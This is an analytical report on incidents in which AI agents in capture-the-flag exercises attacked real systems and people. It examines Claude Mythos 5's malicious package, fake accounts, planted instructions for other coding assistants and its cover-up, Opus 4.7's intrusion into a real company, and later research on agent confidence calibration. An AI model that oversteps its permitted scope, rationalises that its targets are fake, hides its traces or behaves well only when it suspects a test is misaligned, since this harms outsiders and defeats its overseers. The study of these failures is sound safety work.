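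A blunter correction did change the model's actions. The researchers added one line to an output, saying that the host was live on the public internet, not an emulated service or a replica. In these replays, the model never uploaded the package by its original route. The line did not forbid anything, so the fact it stated must have made the difference. A system indifferent to whether its targets were real would have carried on. But in 22% of the replays, the model searched for a simulated place to upload the package instead.

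Mythos 5 therefore fits neither account in its pure form. It stopped when it was certain that the target was real, and continued when it merely might be. A simple cost-benefit rule shows how this could happen. Let p be the probability that the target is real, H the weight the system gives to harming a real target, and B the value it gives to progress on the task. It continues if

p × H < B

A system that continues despite a 5% chance of harm must be giving the harm less than 20 times the weight of the task, and at a 50% chance, less than twice the weight. The same attack can result from underestimating the chance of harm or from giving the harm too little weight. Anthropic calls the second failing recklessness and treats it as separate from biased reasoning. Even with perfectly accurate beliefs, a reckless system would still do harm by acting when the risk was moderate.

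The model's answers under questioning favour the justification account more clearly. At action 81, researchers asked Mythos 5 how likely it was that its target was real, and it said 5%. They pointed out that it had said it would not take this step against a real target, and asked why it was proceeding. The model called the 5% "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1–2% or less. It also argued that registering an account was not itself the harmful act, which is a fair but limited point. In other cases where the model admitted some chance of harm, it responded to the same challenge by returning to claims of certainty 56% of the time, and stopped or scaled down only 7% of the time.

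The model received no new information about the internet between the two answers. If the belief were controlling the action, a conflict between them should have led the model to change the action, but it usually changed the belief instead. A tendency to please the questioner doesn't explain this well, because the question implied that the model should stop.

### Writing a belief into the research model's reasoning

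For the research model, belief had a much clearer effect. In replays from the point where it had recognised the name of a real company, it backed off only 5.5% of the time. When Anthropic substituted a fictitious company's name, it never backed off. The researchers then wrote the beginning of the model's next piece of reasoning themselves (known as prefilling) and let the model continue.

| Inserted beginning | Replays in which the model backed off within ten actions |
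|---|---|
| none | 5.5% |
| neutral | 14% |
| the situation is real | 100% |
| the internet is simulated | 0% |

The neutral text also raised the rate, so 14% is the fairer baseline, but the difference between 100% and 0% is the largest possible. Once this model treated its target as real, it stopped. But the prefilled statement was an extreme intervention, because it gave the model a finished conclusion in its own voice. A real company's name, which the model had to interpret for itself, had the same effect in only about one replay in eighteen.

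This combination suggests that each account explains part of the behaviour. The belief controlled what the model did, and the model's commitment to the task influenced which belief it reached. Correcting the belief would have stopped the attack on that company, but the earlier replays showed that the model would then have searched for other targets that might be simulated.

Anthropic also asked the model whether it would take its next step if it knew that the target was real. In 225 of 300 answers it said it would not, but in 210 of those 225 it went on with its task, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing its plan. A model that sincerely believed the target was simulated would answer in much the same way, so the result doesn't favour either account. Tools that translate the model's internal activity into words showed a small difference in the expected direction,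 with stable signs of rationalisation in ten of the 210 answers and no reliable sign in the answers where the model acknowledged real targets and stopped.

A change to the instructions had a larger effect. The researchers told the model that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, provided it gave a valid justification. The model gave up within four turns in every replay when it was given this option at the point where its target machine had disappeared. It gave up within ten turns in 40% of replays when it was given the option later, while debating whether the internet was real, even though no one had corrected its beliefs about the internet. Because it was allowed to stop, the model often didn't need a theory that made the remaining targets acceptable.

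The fourth incident involved the same pressure but no belief in a simulation. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut itself off from its target by giving it an address that another machine was using. The model recognised that the task had become impossible and tried to quit, but a fault in Anthropic's software prevented it from doing so. It tried to quit seven more times during the session. It then broke into outside systems. Anthropic found no reasoning in which the model called the environment simulated, but in 87% of its pieces of reasoning it treated the machines it was attacking as part of the exercise. Anthropic has not studied this session as closely as the others.

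### A false premise about permission

Claude Opus 4.7's task was to find the name of a particular user in a fictional company's chat application. After about 1,800 actions without success, it searched more widely and found the live website of a real company with a nearly identical name. It knew that this company was real, and it downloaded all the users' email addresses, read their data, deleted an account and retrieved chat histories. It made the same mistake about the company in four separate runs and acted most aggressively in this one.

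When Anthropic questioned the model at points during the attack, the model said the company was real in 89% of answers and that it had authorisation in 75%. Its reasons were that it could reach the site from the exercise network and that the names matched. When asked what kind of system it was attacking, it gave an average probability of 47% to a real company working with the organisers, 27% to something built for the exercise, and 25% to a real company with no connection to the exercise, yet it continued the attack. In replays of key moments, it questioned the site's ownership or its own authorisation only 1.5% of the time.

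The researchers then tested the two possible premises separately, by adding information about either the company's reality or the model's permission.

| What the researchers added | Only read pages or data | Changed data, scanned or tried to bypass a login | Any action against the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 47.9% | 20.8% | 69% |
| a registration record for a business several years old | 50.0% | 16.7% | 67% |
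| a banner on the company's system denying permission | 20.8% | 2.1% | 23% |
| an operator's note prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The registration record made no difference, as one would expect, because the model already believed what the record showed. The banner cut actions by two thirds and almost eliminated the more aggressive ones. A reader of the transcript who concluded that Opus 4.7 needed better evidence that the company was real would have chosen the wrong premise to correct.

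Of Anthropic's cases, this one best supports the mistaken-belief account, but the experiment does not isolate belief as cleanly as the statement about the public internet did for Mythos 5. A banner or note denying access both informs the model and gives it a rule, and the model could obey the rule even if it had never believed that access was allowed. The model's answers also suggest that its belief in permission was shallow. When the researchers asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's production system, the model conceded every time that it did not, without needing any new facts. In one exchange, it had just put the probability of authorisation at 95%.

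This kind of neglect differs from holding a false belief stubbornly or because it is convenient. The model had never examined the premise, so one well-chosen question was enough to overturn it. Mythos 5, by contrast, had raised the relevant question itself early in its session and then found arguments to dismiss it.

### The UK institute's incident

The incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is harder to blame on misleading instructions, because nobody had told the models that the internet was off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran its exercise 122 times with seven models and found 19 actions beyond the permitted scope across ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The institute has found no resulting harm.

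In its attack on the software project, Mythos 5 created fake accounts and hid instructions where it expected other people's AI coding assistants to read them. When someone challenged its code in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. In another sequence, an agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others working on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

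The cover-up does not prove that the agent knew its victim was real. An agent that believed the maintainer was a character in the exercise would also try to fool him, as part of the exercise. In August, AISI said its analysis of what the agent had believed gave "a mixed picture".

The first factor in the institute's explanation was the model's persistence in a difficult task. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt also led the model to wrongly believe that no permitted solution existed. That false premise would make an attack on outsiders look necessary, but it can't be the whole cause, because the model behaved the same way in some runs where it had all the instructions it needed for the intended solution.

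### Attacks on people whom the model called real

In October Järviniemi and colleagues published a test of how Mythos 5's beliefs related to its actions. They started from the point in the session where the model was about to submit its malicious code, and summarised everything before it using the exercise's normal procedure. They corrected the summary's misleading wording, then added between zero and 16 clarifications. For example, they clarified that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise, that the maintainer was not an authorised target, that the attack would have consequences for real people, and that it would not lead to the flag.

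Starting from each version of the summary, the model answered direct questions about the maintainer in one copy of the session and continued its task in another for up to 50 turns, with a simulator supplying the results of its commands. Each of ten models completed 225 continuations, 25 at each of nine levels of clarification.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to say more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would do harm, but its rate of attack did not change. With all 16, it continued the attack in every one of the 25 samples, which puts the underlying rate above about 89% with 95% confidence. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", in which they repeated that the maintainers were real and told the model to undo what it had already done to them. It still attacked in three of 25 samples. In one of these, it first reasoned about the contradiction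 between that section and other parts of the summary.

Here the correction changed what Mythos 5 said but not what it did, as the justification account predicts. Two details complicate this interpretation. The edited summary still listed the attack among the next steps, so the model was also continuing a plan it had apparently written for itself. And if commitment to finding the flag were the only cause, the model should have dropped the attack after reading that it would not lead to the flag. Either it did not accept that clarification, or it was following the plan without reconsidering the reason for it.

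The gap between answer and action may also arise because the model did not have the relevant belief in mind when it acted. A question directs attention to harm in a way that a continuing task may not. The models that attacked reasoned explicitly about harm to real people in only 11% to 57% of their attacking runs. In the rest, the model could have given the right answer if someone had asked. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training for good conduct may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, though they lack the information about Anthropic's training needed to test this.

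For the premise "the maintainer is simulated", this means that a developer who tested Mythos 5 by asking it about a clearly explained version of the situation would have got the answer that the attack was wrong, and could have concluded that the problem was solved.

Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also frequently attacked in circumstances where they said that doing so would harm real people. Claude Opus 5.5 never continued the attack. The gap between the models' answers and actions depended on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap remained clear for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, but was slight at most for Mythos 5.1 and the two OpenAI models. They left GPT-6 Astra out of this comparison because it so often recognised that the environment was simulated.

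All the models tested gave some of the invalid arguments that Mythos 5 relied on to conclude that the maintainer was simulated. One of these arguments illustrates the justification account: a proper exercise would never require an attack on an uninvolved stranger, so this person cannot be an uninvolved stranger. A model that argues this way uses a rule against harming outsiders as evidence that its target is not an outsider. The premise about proper exercises is reasonable, but the conclusion follows only if the attack is already part of the exercise.

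### Replications in simulated environments

Both organisations then built new exercises to measure how common the behaviour was. Järviniemi and colleagues wrote 100 scenarios, each with a stated target and a summary of failed attempts to reach it, and counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise. Anthropic built tasks that could only be solved by going outside the stated scope. It ran the test 150 times and counted the runs that included a severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, planting a backdoored package, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system.

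| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code (Järviniemi and colleagues) | Took a severely harmful action (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | not tested |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | not tested |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | not tested |

Mythos 5 was the worst in both tests, but the results for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 are far apart. Anthropic's measure covers more kinds of harm, and an automated auditor tried to provoke them, so its rates are probably higher than a fixed environment would produce. The improvement is also only relative to Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8. In the same Anthropic test, the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 took severely harmful actions in 21% and 22% of runs. Anthropic warns against relying on the exact order.

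In every harmful run of Anthropic's test, the model had described something in its situation as fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted the infrastructure as real but called the people bots or actors. No model did severe harm after stating that both the infrastructure and the people were real. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 concluded less often than Mythos 5 that the environment was fake, and were also less likely to act harmfully when they did.

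The belief always accompanied the harm, but both accounts predict this pattern, which also appeared in the 60 runs described earlier, so it doesn't favour the mistaken-belief account. A more basic problem is that the models were right that the environment was fake. A simulator was producing the websites, and a language model was writing the messages from supposed people, sometimes recognisably so. When a model correctly infers that nobody can be harmed, its attack is much less troubling than the same attack on a real maintainer. The replication shows what models do when they believe an environment is fake, but it can't show how they would behave if that belief were false.

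The institute's test has the same difficulty, especially for GPT-6 Astra. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that this model took unsanctioned actions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. But in 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included a statement that its command results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for the others. Järviniemi and colleagues reply that the attacks were still outside the model's instructions, which is true whether or not anyone could have been hurt.

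The transcripts also show that believing it is in a simulation is only one way a model can justify an attack. Reasoning about undesirable effects in the real world appeared in 40% of the runs in which Mythos 5 attacked and 99% of those in which GPT-6 Astra did. The models sometimes accepted side effects on others, decided that the task's scope permitted the attack, or treated a routine message to continue as authorisation. A model trained never to assume that its surroundings are fake could still justify an attack in these other ways.

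The models also held back for different reasons. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and the three newest Claude models (Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Opus 5) mostly reasoned that an attack was out of scope or harmful. Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, such as failing to open an account. GPT-5.5's score of 0% is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's because a more capable model with the same dispositions might get past those obstacles.

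### Why newer models behaved better

Anthropic scored models for biased reasoning in 12 simulated scenarios, from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). Mythos 5 averaged about 4, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged less than 2. Anthropic attributes the improvement mainly to training. During reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards successful behaviour, Opus 5's average fell from about 4.4 early on to about 1.7 at the end. Adding more training environments designed to teach good conduct also lowered the score.

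In a further experiment, Anthropic trained a version of Opus 4.8 to reward hack, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task properly. The model was then tested in a simplified copy of an earlier incident involving OpenAI's models. It attacked a simulated Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary Claude models did. This fits the hypothesis of Järviniemi and colleagues that training may favour models whose conclusions depend partly on whether acting on them helps to complete a task.

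Anthropic searched its training records and found only limited support for that hypothesis. Mild forms of biased reasoning appeared in roughly 2% to 4% of training episodes, most often when a model noted that the tests wouldn't check something, but the rate did not rise during training. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's episodes, the model excused bad behaviour by saying it was in a simulation. These episodes were concentrated in computer-use tasks, some of which had no working solution. The biased-reasoning score also doesn't explain why Mythos 5 stood out, since several older models scored worse.

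Järviniemi and colleagues offer a rival explanation for the improvement, which is that newer Claude models are better at recognising when their conduct is being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test in only 2% of its runs, while the later models did so much more often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) presents this as a disagreement between the two organisations, but the institute claims only that its data cannot show which explanation is right.

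A model may attack more freely than it would in the real world if it thinks its targets are fake, but it may hold back if it thinks researchers are examining its behaviour. If the newer models show restraint because they think they are being tested, that restraint also depends on a premise that will often be false in ordinary use.

A rough calculation shows how much work that belief would have to do. Let a be the share of runs in which a model suspects a test of its conduct, and suppose that it never attacks in those runs. If it attacks at rate r in the others, then

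overall attack rate = (1 − a) × r

For Mythos 5, if a is 2% and the overall rate is 60%, r is about 61%. With the same r, Opus 5 would have to suspect a test in about 98% of its runs to bring the overall rate down to 1%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, cites Anthropic's estimate that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 32% of Opus 5's audit transcripts. At that level of awareness, the same r would give an attack rate of about 42%. The comparison is loose because the audits covered different situations and the institute's scenarios may be much easier to recognise as tests. Still, it suggests that awareness is unlikely to explain the whole improvement unless the newer models almost always recognise the institute's test.

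Replays of the original incidents avoid part of the difficulty, because the contents of each session before the replayed turn came from the real internet. Anthropic placed newer models at the decisive point in each of three sessions and let them take one turn. Mythos 5.1 declined to proceed in about 85% of replays of the Mythos 5 session, 75% of the research model's and 82% of Opus 4.7's. Mythos 5 declined in about 23% of replays of its own session. Opus 5 always declined in the Mythos 5 session, but almost never in the research model's, where the next step was to start on the neighbouring machines. These models might still have suspected a test, and cheema notes that Anthropic has published little about how much such suspicions change its models' behaviour.

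## Calibrated uncertainty and its limits

If an agent could accurately state how likely it was to be wrong, its operators could step in only when the risk was high, without having to find out what it believed or whether it had reasoned fairly. For this to work, the agent's stated confidence has to match its success rate and be lower in the cases that go wrong.

### Calibration and discrimination

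A system is calibrated if it succeeds on 80% of the tasks where it claims 80% confidence, and likewise for every other figure. If q is the stated confidence, then

P(success | stated confidence = q) = q

Researchers usually summarise the departure from this ideal as the expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort the predictions into bins by stated confidence, typically ten, and find the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the actual success rate. They then average the gaps, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the predictions:

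ECE = Σ (share of predictions in the bin) × | success rate − average confidence |

An ECE of 0 is perfect.

Discrimination is the ability to rank successes above failures. It is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counted as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. It is the average of (q − outcome)², where q is the stated confidence and the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so lower is better.

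The table shows three invented agents that each attempt 100 tasks and succeed on 70.

| Agent | Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% on every task | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| B | 95% on the 70 successes, 85% on the 30 failures | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| C | 90% on 60 tasks (54 succeed), 40% on 40 tasks (16 succeed) | 0 | 0.79 | 0.15 |

Agent A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help an operator choose which tasks to check. Agent B is badly overconfident, yet an operator who knew its record could catch every failure by checking all tasks where its confidence is below 90%. B is also easier to fix, because someone can relabel its confidence scores. Relabelling A's scores without changing their order would not help, because the AUROC would stay the same.

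A more capable model does not necessarily have better-calibrated confidence. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which tested 15 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate, but Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score, 0.103, where lower is better. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score from guessing among four options and always reporting 25% confidence.

### How confident agents are

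Most research on uncertainty in language models still concerns single questions, as Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*. Several recent studies have measured uncertainty in agents, and all found overconfidence.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 difficult software repairs. They then asked other instances of each model how likely the work was to succeed. Some saw only the task and the code, while others reviewed the finished repair.

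| Model | Actual success | Predicted after reviewing the repair | AUROC before any work | AUROC after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All three models were slightly worse at telling successes from failures after seeing the repair than before. With 100 tasks, none of these differences is statistically significant on its own, but Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking repair distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. In one case, an instance that had seen only the task estimated a 45% chance of success, because the fix depended on an exact setting that the agent might not know. A reviewer of the finished code found the logic sound and estimated 82%, but the repair failed.

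Agreement between the models did not make their predictions reliable either. Before any work began, all three made the same prediction, success or failure, for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. An operator who treated them as three independent opinions would have been badly misled.

Calibration was best when Kaddour and colleagues told reviewers to search for bugs before estimating the chance of success. Expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5. In one case, an ordinary reviewer estimated an 85% chance that a one-line fix for a library catalogue would work, but the fix failed. A reviewer searching for bugs had estimated 25% after noticing that a later function would still leave out the new field.

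For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the search for bugs lowered confidence by almost the same amount on good repairs (11 points) as on bad ones (12 points), so its estimates became lower but hardly better at distinguishing the two. A standard statistical correction of its original estimates brought the ECE down to 0.01. The other two models lost more confidence on bad repairs than on good ones, by 18 points against 5 for Gemini and 16 against 8 for Claude. This change is more useful, though the sample is again too small to be sure of it.

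Models became less confident during a task in one study and more confident in another. Kaddour and colleagues showed fresh instances a partly finished session, and Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, below its true success rate. The drop was similar for tasks that went on to succeed and tasks that failed. In an earlier study, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Barkan, Black and Sourbut asked agents about their own progress after every tool call on 499 software tasks. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went on. The comparison is loose because the models and tasks differed, but an agent may well judge its own unfinished work more favorably than a fresh instance does. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found a similar bias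 in multiple-choice questions. Models gave some wrong answers almost no credence when a user proposed them, but up to 60% when the answers were their own.

Barkan and colleagues also tested whether models act on their estimates of their own success. They offered each model nine coding contracts in a row, paying $1 for success and charging $1 for failure, and chose the tasks so that the model could do half of them. After some failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts, and it made a profit. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly everything and roughly broke even. Every model's decisions were approximately rational given its own estimates, so the losses came from overestimating its chances of success.

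Success on web research tasks is even harder to predict. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran five open models on three sets of difficult questions and asked them to state their confidence at every step. Halfway through, the models' average confidence was 77%, but they succeeded only 31% of the time. The AUROC of stated confidence was then about 0.60, and none of the measures based on token probabilities did better. At the end of the task, the AUROC of stated confidence rose to 0.85, but the models were still overconfident, with an average confidence of 65%.

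The late jump may have occurred because the agents' confidence halfway through often concerned an approach they later abandoned. In one set of questions, they switched lines of search an average of 8.5 times per session. Agents changed direction less often on command-line tasks, where early actions alter files and limit later options. The halfway AUROC on those tasks was between 0.66 and 0.78 for the three models tested.

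Li and colleagues recommend waiting until the agent finishes and restarting it if its final confidence is low. That works for web searches, which can be repeated without harm. It would not have helped in the Mythos 5 incident, where the model published its malicious package about three quarters of the way through the session.

### Training a model to state its confidence

To counter the incentive to guess that ordinary training creates, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, made the model state a confidence q with each answer and subtracted a penalty for the error in q:

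reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward works out as

p² − (q − p)²

The second term disappears when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of success. The remaining term, p², increases with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Suppose its best answer has a 30% chance of being right. Its expected score is −0.40 if it claims certainty and 0.09 if it says 30%.

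A logarithmic penalty also encourages honest probabilities, but it would give that honest 30% answer an expected reward of about −0.31. The model could get a higher reward, 0, by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero. The squared penalty avoids this because it can never exceed 1.

Damani and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions that each required facts from two paragraphs. They had deleted one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. On such questions, the model's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.37 with the ordinary reward and 0.03 with the new one, while its accuracy was 63% and 62% respectively. Prompting the model trained with the ordinary reward to reason about its uncertainty reduced its ECE only to 0.34.

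On six other sets of questions, the model trained with the new reward had an expected calibration error of 0.21, much lower than the 0.46 with the ordinary reward but still large. It also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be true. Its near-perfect calibration therefore applied to questions like those in its training, many of which had missing evidence.

A second method leaves the agent alone and trains a separate program to judge it. The calibrator that Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, built works in three stages:

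1. It collects the probability that the model gave to each token it wrote, over the whole session.
2. It reduces these to 48 numbers, which describe how confidence changed between steps, how much it varied within a step, how the first and last steps looked, and how long the session was.
3. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability of success. The weights come from past sessions whose outcomes are known.

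On a set of very hard exam questions, the agent's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.66, compared with 0.03 for a version of the calibrator that keeps only the most useful numbers. The AUROC rose only from 0.61 to 0.64, so the calibrator seems to have learned mainly that the agent usually failed such questions, and very little about which ones it would get right.

How well a calibrator worked also depended on the kind of task. One trained on simple factual questions worked well on other questions that required looking up facts, but on graduate-level science its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.30, compared with 0.10 for one trained on those science questions. When Zhang and colleagues trained a calibrator on seven sets of questions, its ECE was 0.12 on an eighth set of tasks requiring planning and tools, slightly better than one trained on that set alone. Variety in training therefore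 helps, but these tests did not measure how a calibrator would treat a session that went smoothly because of a false briefing.

The third method trains the agent's confidence at each step against the eventual outcome. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, used text-based simulations of household tasks. The agent attempted each task six times and stated at every step how likely the attempt was to succeed. When an attempt ended with outcome Y (1 for success, 0 for failure), the agent received a reward of 1 − (c − Y)² for the confidence c it had stated at each step, in addition to its reward for completing the task.

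With four variants of this reward, the ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of the fall came from learning that attempts usually failed. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, and average confidence dropped from 48% to between 8% and 16%. The models also got somewhat better at telling successful attempts from failed ones, as the AUROC over the first three steps rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79.

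Hathidara then compared attempts at the same task. In the household simulation, the trained agent had learned to recognise earlier which tasks it would fail, but training had not detectably improved its ability to tell a good attempt from a bad one. In a second text game, training did improve this ability, but only in the first few steps.

An agent that can recognise risky tasks might learn to be wary of a false premise in the task itself, such as a briefing that wrongly says there is no internet access. If the agent adopts the premise partway through, as Mythos 5 did in the UK institute's exercise, it has to recognise a bad attempt instead. The experiments used models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the ones in the 2026 incidents, so the larger models might be better at recognising both risky tasks and bad attempts.

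### Right on average and wrong on one class

An agent can be perfectly calibrated overall and still fail every task of one kind. Suppose it reports 90% confidence on each of 1,000 tasks and succeeds on 900, but fails all 50 tasks that rest on a false premise.

| Tasks | Number | Stated confidence | Successes | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True premise | 950 | 90% | 900 | 94.7% |
| False premise | 50 | 90% | 0 | 0% |
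| All | 1,000 | 90% | 900 | 90% |

The agent's expected calibration error is 0 because two errors cancel. The agent succeeds 45 more times than it predicted on tasks with a true premise, and 45 fewer times on the others. If its developers tested it only on tasks with true premises, they would conclude that it was slightly underconfident.

Measuring discrimination as well would reveal this agent's problem, because its AUROC is only 0.5. But a slightly better agent could pass that test too. Half of the 100 failures come from false premises and half from ordinary mistakes. Suppose the agent were always less confident on its ordinary failures than on its successes, but equally confident on its successes and the tasks with false premises. Its AUROC would be 0.75, well above most of the results for agents partway through a task, but its confidence still wouldn't help anyone identify the 50 failures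 that came from false premises.

There is some evidence that models fail on questions with a false premise in particular. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) audited a small language model that runs on users' devices. The model made up an answer to 69% of 110 such questions, which included requests for a property of something that doesn't exist. It wrongly refused fewer than 1% of 150 ordinary questions, so its performance on those gave little sign of the problem. On a separate set of factual questions, its confidence was close to 100% almost regardless of whether it was right. Comparable models from the Gemma and Llama families made up answers less often, by 43 and 56 percentage points, so the fault is not inevitable even in small models.

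A stricter standard would require calibration within each class. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), a paper on fairness between groups of people, calls this multicalibration. It requires a predictor to be approximately calibrated on every group in a chosen collection, and the groups may overlap. Our agent would fail this standard if one of the groups were "tasks with a false premise".

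However, a person or program must be able to identify the group before the outcome is known. The definition covers only groups that can be identified efficiently from the available data, and according to the same work, nobody can reasonably expect accuracy on a group that becomes identifiable only afterwards. If the agent can't distinguish the 50 tasks from the other 950, 90% is the best estimate it can give, and a reward for calibration will teach it to give that estimate. The reward can help only if something distinguishes the 50 tasks and the agent has seen enough similar cases in training.

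Developers can at least create such cases on purpose. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) proposes varying the evidence in a controlled way and measuring how often a particular model succeeds with each version, instead of labelling each question as answerable or not. Such a test would report the success rate and average confidence for intact briefings, briefings with a fact removed and briefings with a fact changed, so it would show our agent's 90% confidence alongside a success rate of 0%.

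### Doubt about a step and doubt about the premise

When an agent says it is 90% confident, the number alone doesn't show whether the remaining 10% reflects doubt that its code will run or doubt that it is connected to the right database. In the first case the agent should test the code. In the second it should check which database it is connected to, because improving the code won't prevent damage to the wrong one.

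Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) argue in *Position* that the usual categories of uncertainty fit interactive agents badly. They propose studying "underspecification uncertainties", which arise when a user leaves out information or does not fully define the task. These are much closer to doubt about a premise than to doubt about a step in the reasoning.

Measures based on token probabilities are particularly likely to miss doubt about a premise. A model computes each token's probability given all the preceding text, including the briefing. If the briefing says that the network is sealed, sentences that assume this become more probable. High token probabilities therefore show that the model's writing fits what it has read. We should expect this fit even when the briefing is false, if the reasoning from it is valid. Estimating the chance that the conclusion is right also requires accounting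 for the chance that the premise is false, as the formula of Ord and colleagues does.

Attaching a probability to each claim is one way to keep the two kinds of doubt apart. *Agent-BRACE* (2026) trains one model to write a list of separate claims about the state of the world, each with a word for its likelihood, and another to choose actions based on that list. In text games, with models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, the labels were well calibrated and became more accurate as evidence accumulated. But the method can't label an assumption that the model never writes down.

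Another problem with training confidence on outcomes is how success is defined. In a capture-the-flag exercise, an agent that got the flag by breaking into an uninvolved company would count as successful, and training would reward its confidence. The agent could be perfectly calibrated about retrieving flags and still be wrong about whose computers it was attacking. To train its confidence about whether a system is real or part of the exercise, developers would need sessions where they know the answer, and would have to score the agent's answers to that question separately.

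### The revised probability in the Mythos 5 session

Anthropic asked Mythos 5 for a probability about its premise. The model first gave 5%, citing what it took for a fake certificate chain and a simulated clock, and leaving a small remainder for the possibility that a proxy was intercepting genuine traffic. When challenged, it lowered the figure to 1–2% or less.

In odds, 5% is 1 to 19, while 1–2% is between 1 to 99 and 1 to 49. Bayes' rule justifies that drop only if there is new evidence between 2.6 and 5.2 times as likely in a simulation as on the real internet. The challenge supplied no such evidence, and the revision made the estimate worse because the target was real.

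One wrong estimate can't show that a system is badly calibrated, since events with a 5% probability happen one time in twenty. It is more revealing to check whether the system changes its actions to fit its estimates or the reverse. Models in the contract experiment chose actions that fit their estimates, whereas Mythos 5, when challenged, withdrew its admissions of possible harm 56% of the time and stopped or narrowed its actions only 7% of the time.

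Better calibration training might reduce this tendency, but most of it scores estimates that don't affect what the model may do next. When a low estimate would stop the task, the model has a reason to report a higher one. Operators could lessen the problem by recording the first estimate and having separate software act on it, so that the model can't revise it after learning its consequences. The 5% estimate would then have remained in place, although it was still far too low.

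### What imperfect confidence is good for

A defender of these methods can reply that confidence doesn't have to be perfect to be useful, because people can't review everything an agent does and a rough ranking is better than choosing at random. The final confidence scores in the web research study support this. When Li and colleagues flagged every session that ended with a confidence below 90%, 88% of the flagged sessions had failed, and the flags caught 76% of all failures. Overall, 62% of sessions failed. Out of 100 sessions, a reviewer would therefore examine about 54 and find about 47 of the 62 failures, compared with about 33 if the 54 were picked at random. About a third of the remaining sessions would still be failures, which is far too many to accept unread in serious work.

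The same rule was nearly useless halfway through a session. It caught 96% of the eventual failures, but only because it flagged almost every session, and 64% of the flagged sessions later failed. Hathidara's small agent gave a more useful early signal after training. Of the 10% of early steps where it was most confident, 56% to 66% belonged to successful attempts, compared with 49% before training and 20% for early steps in general.

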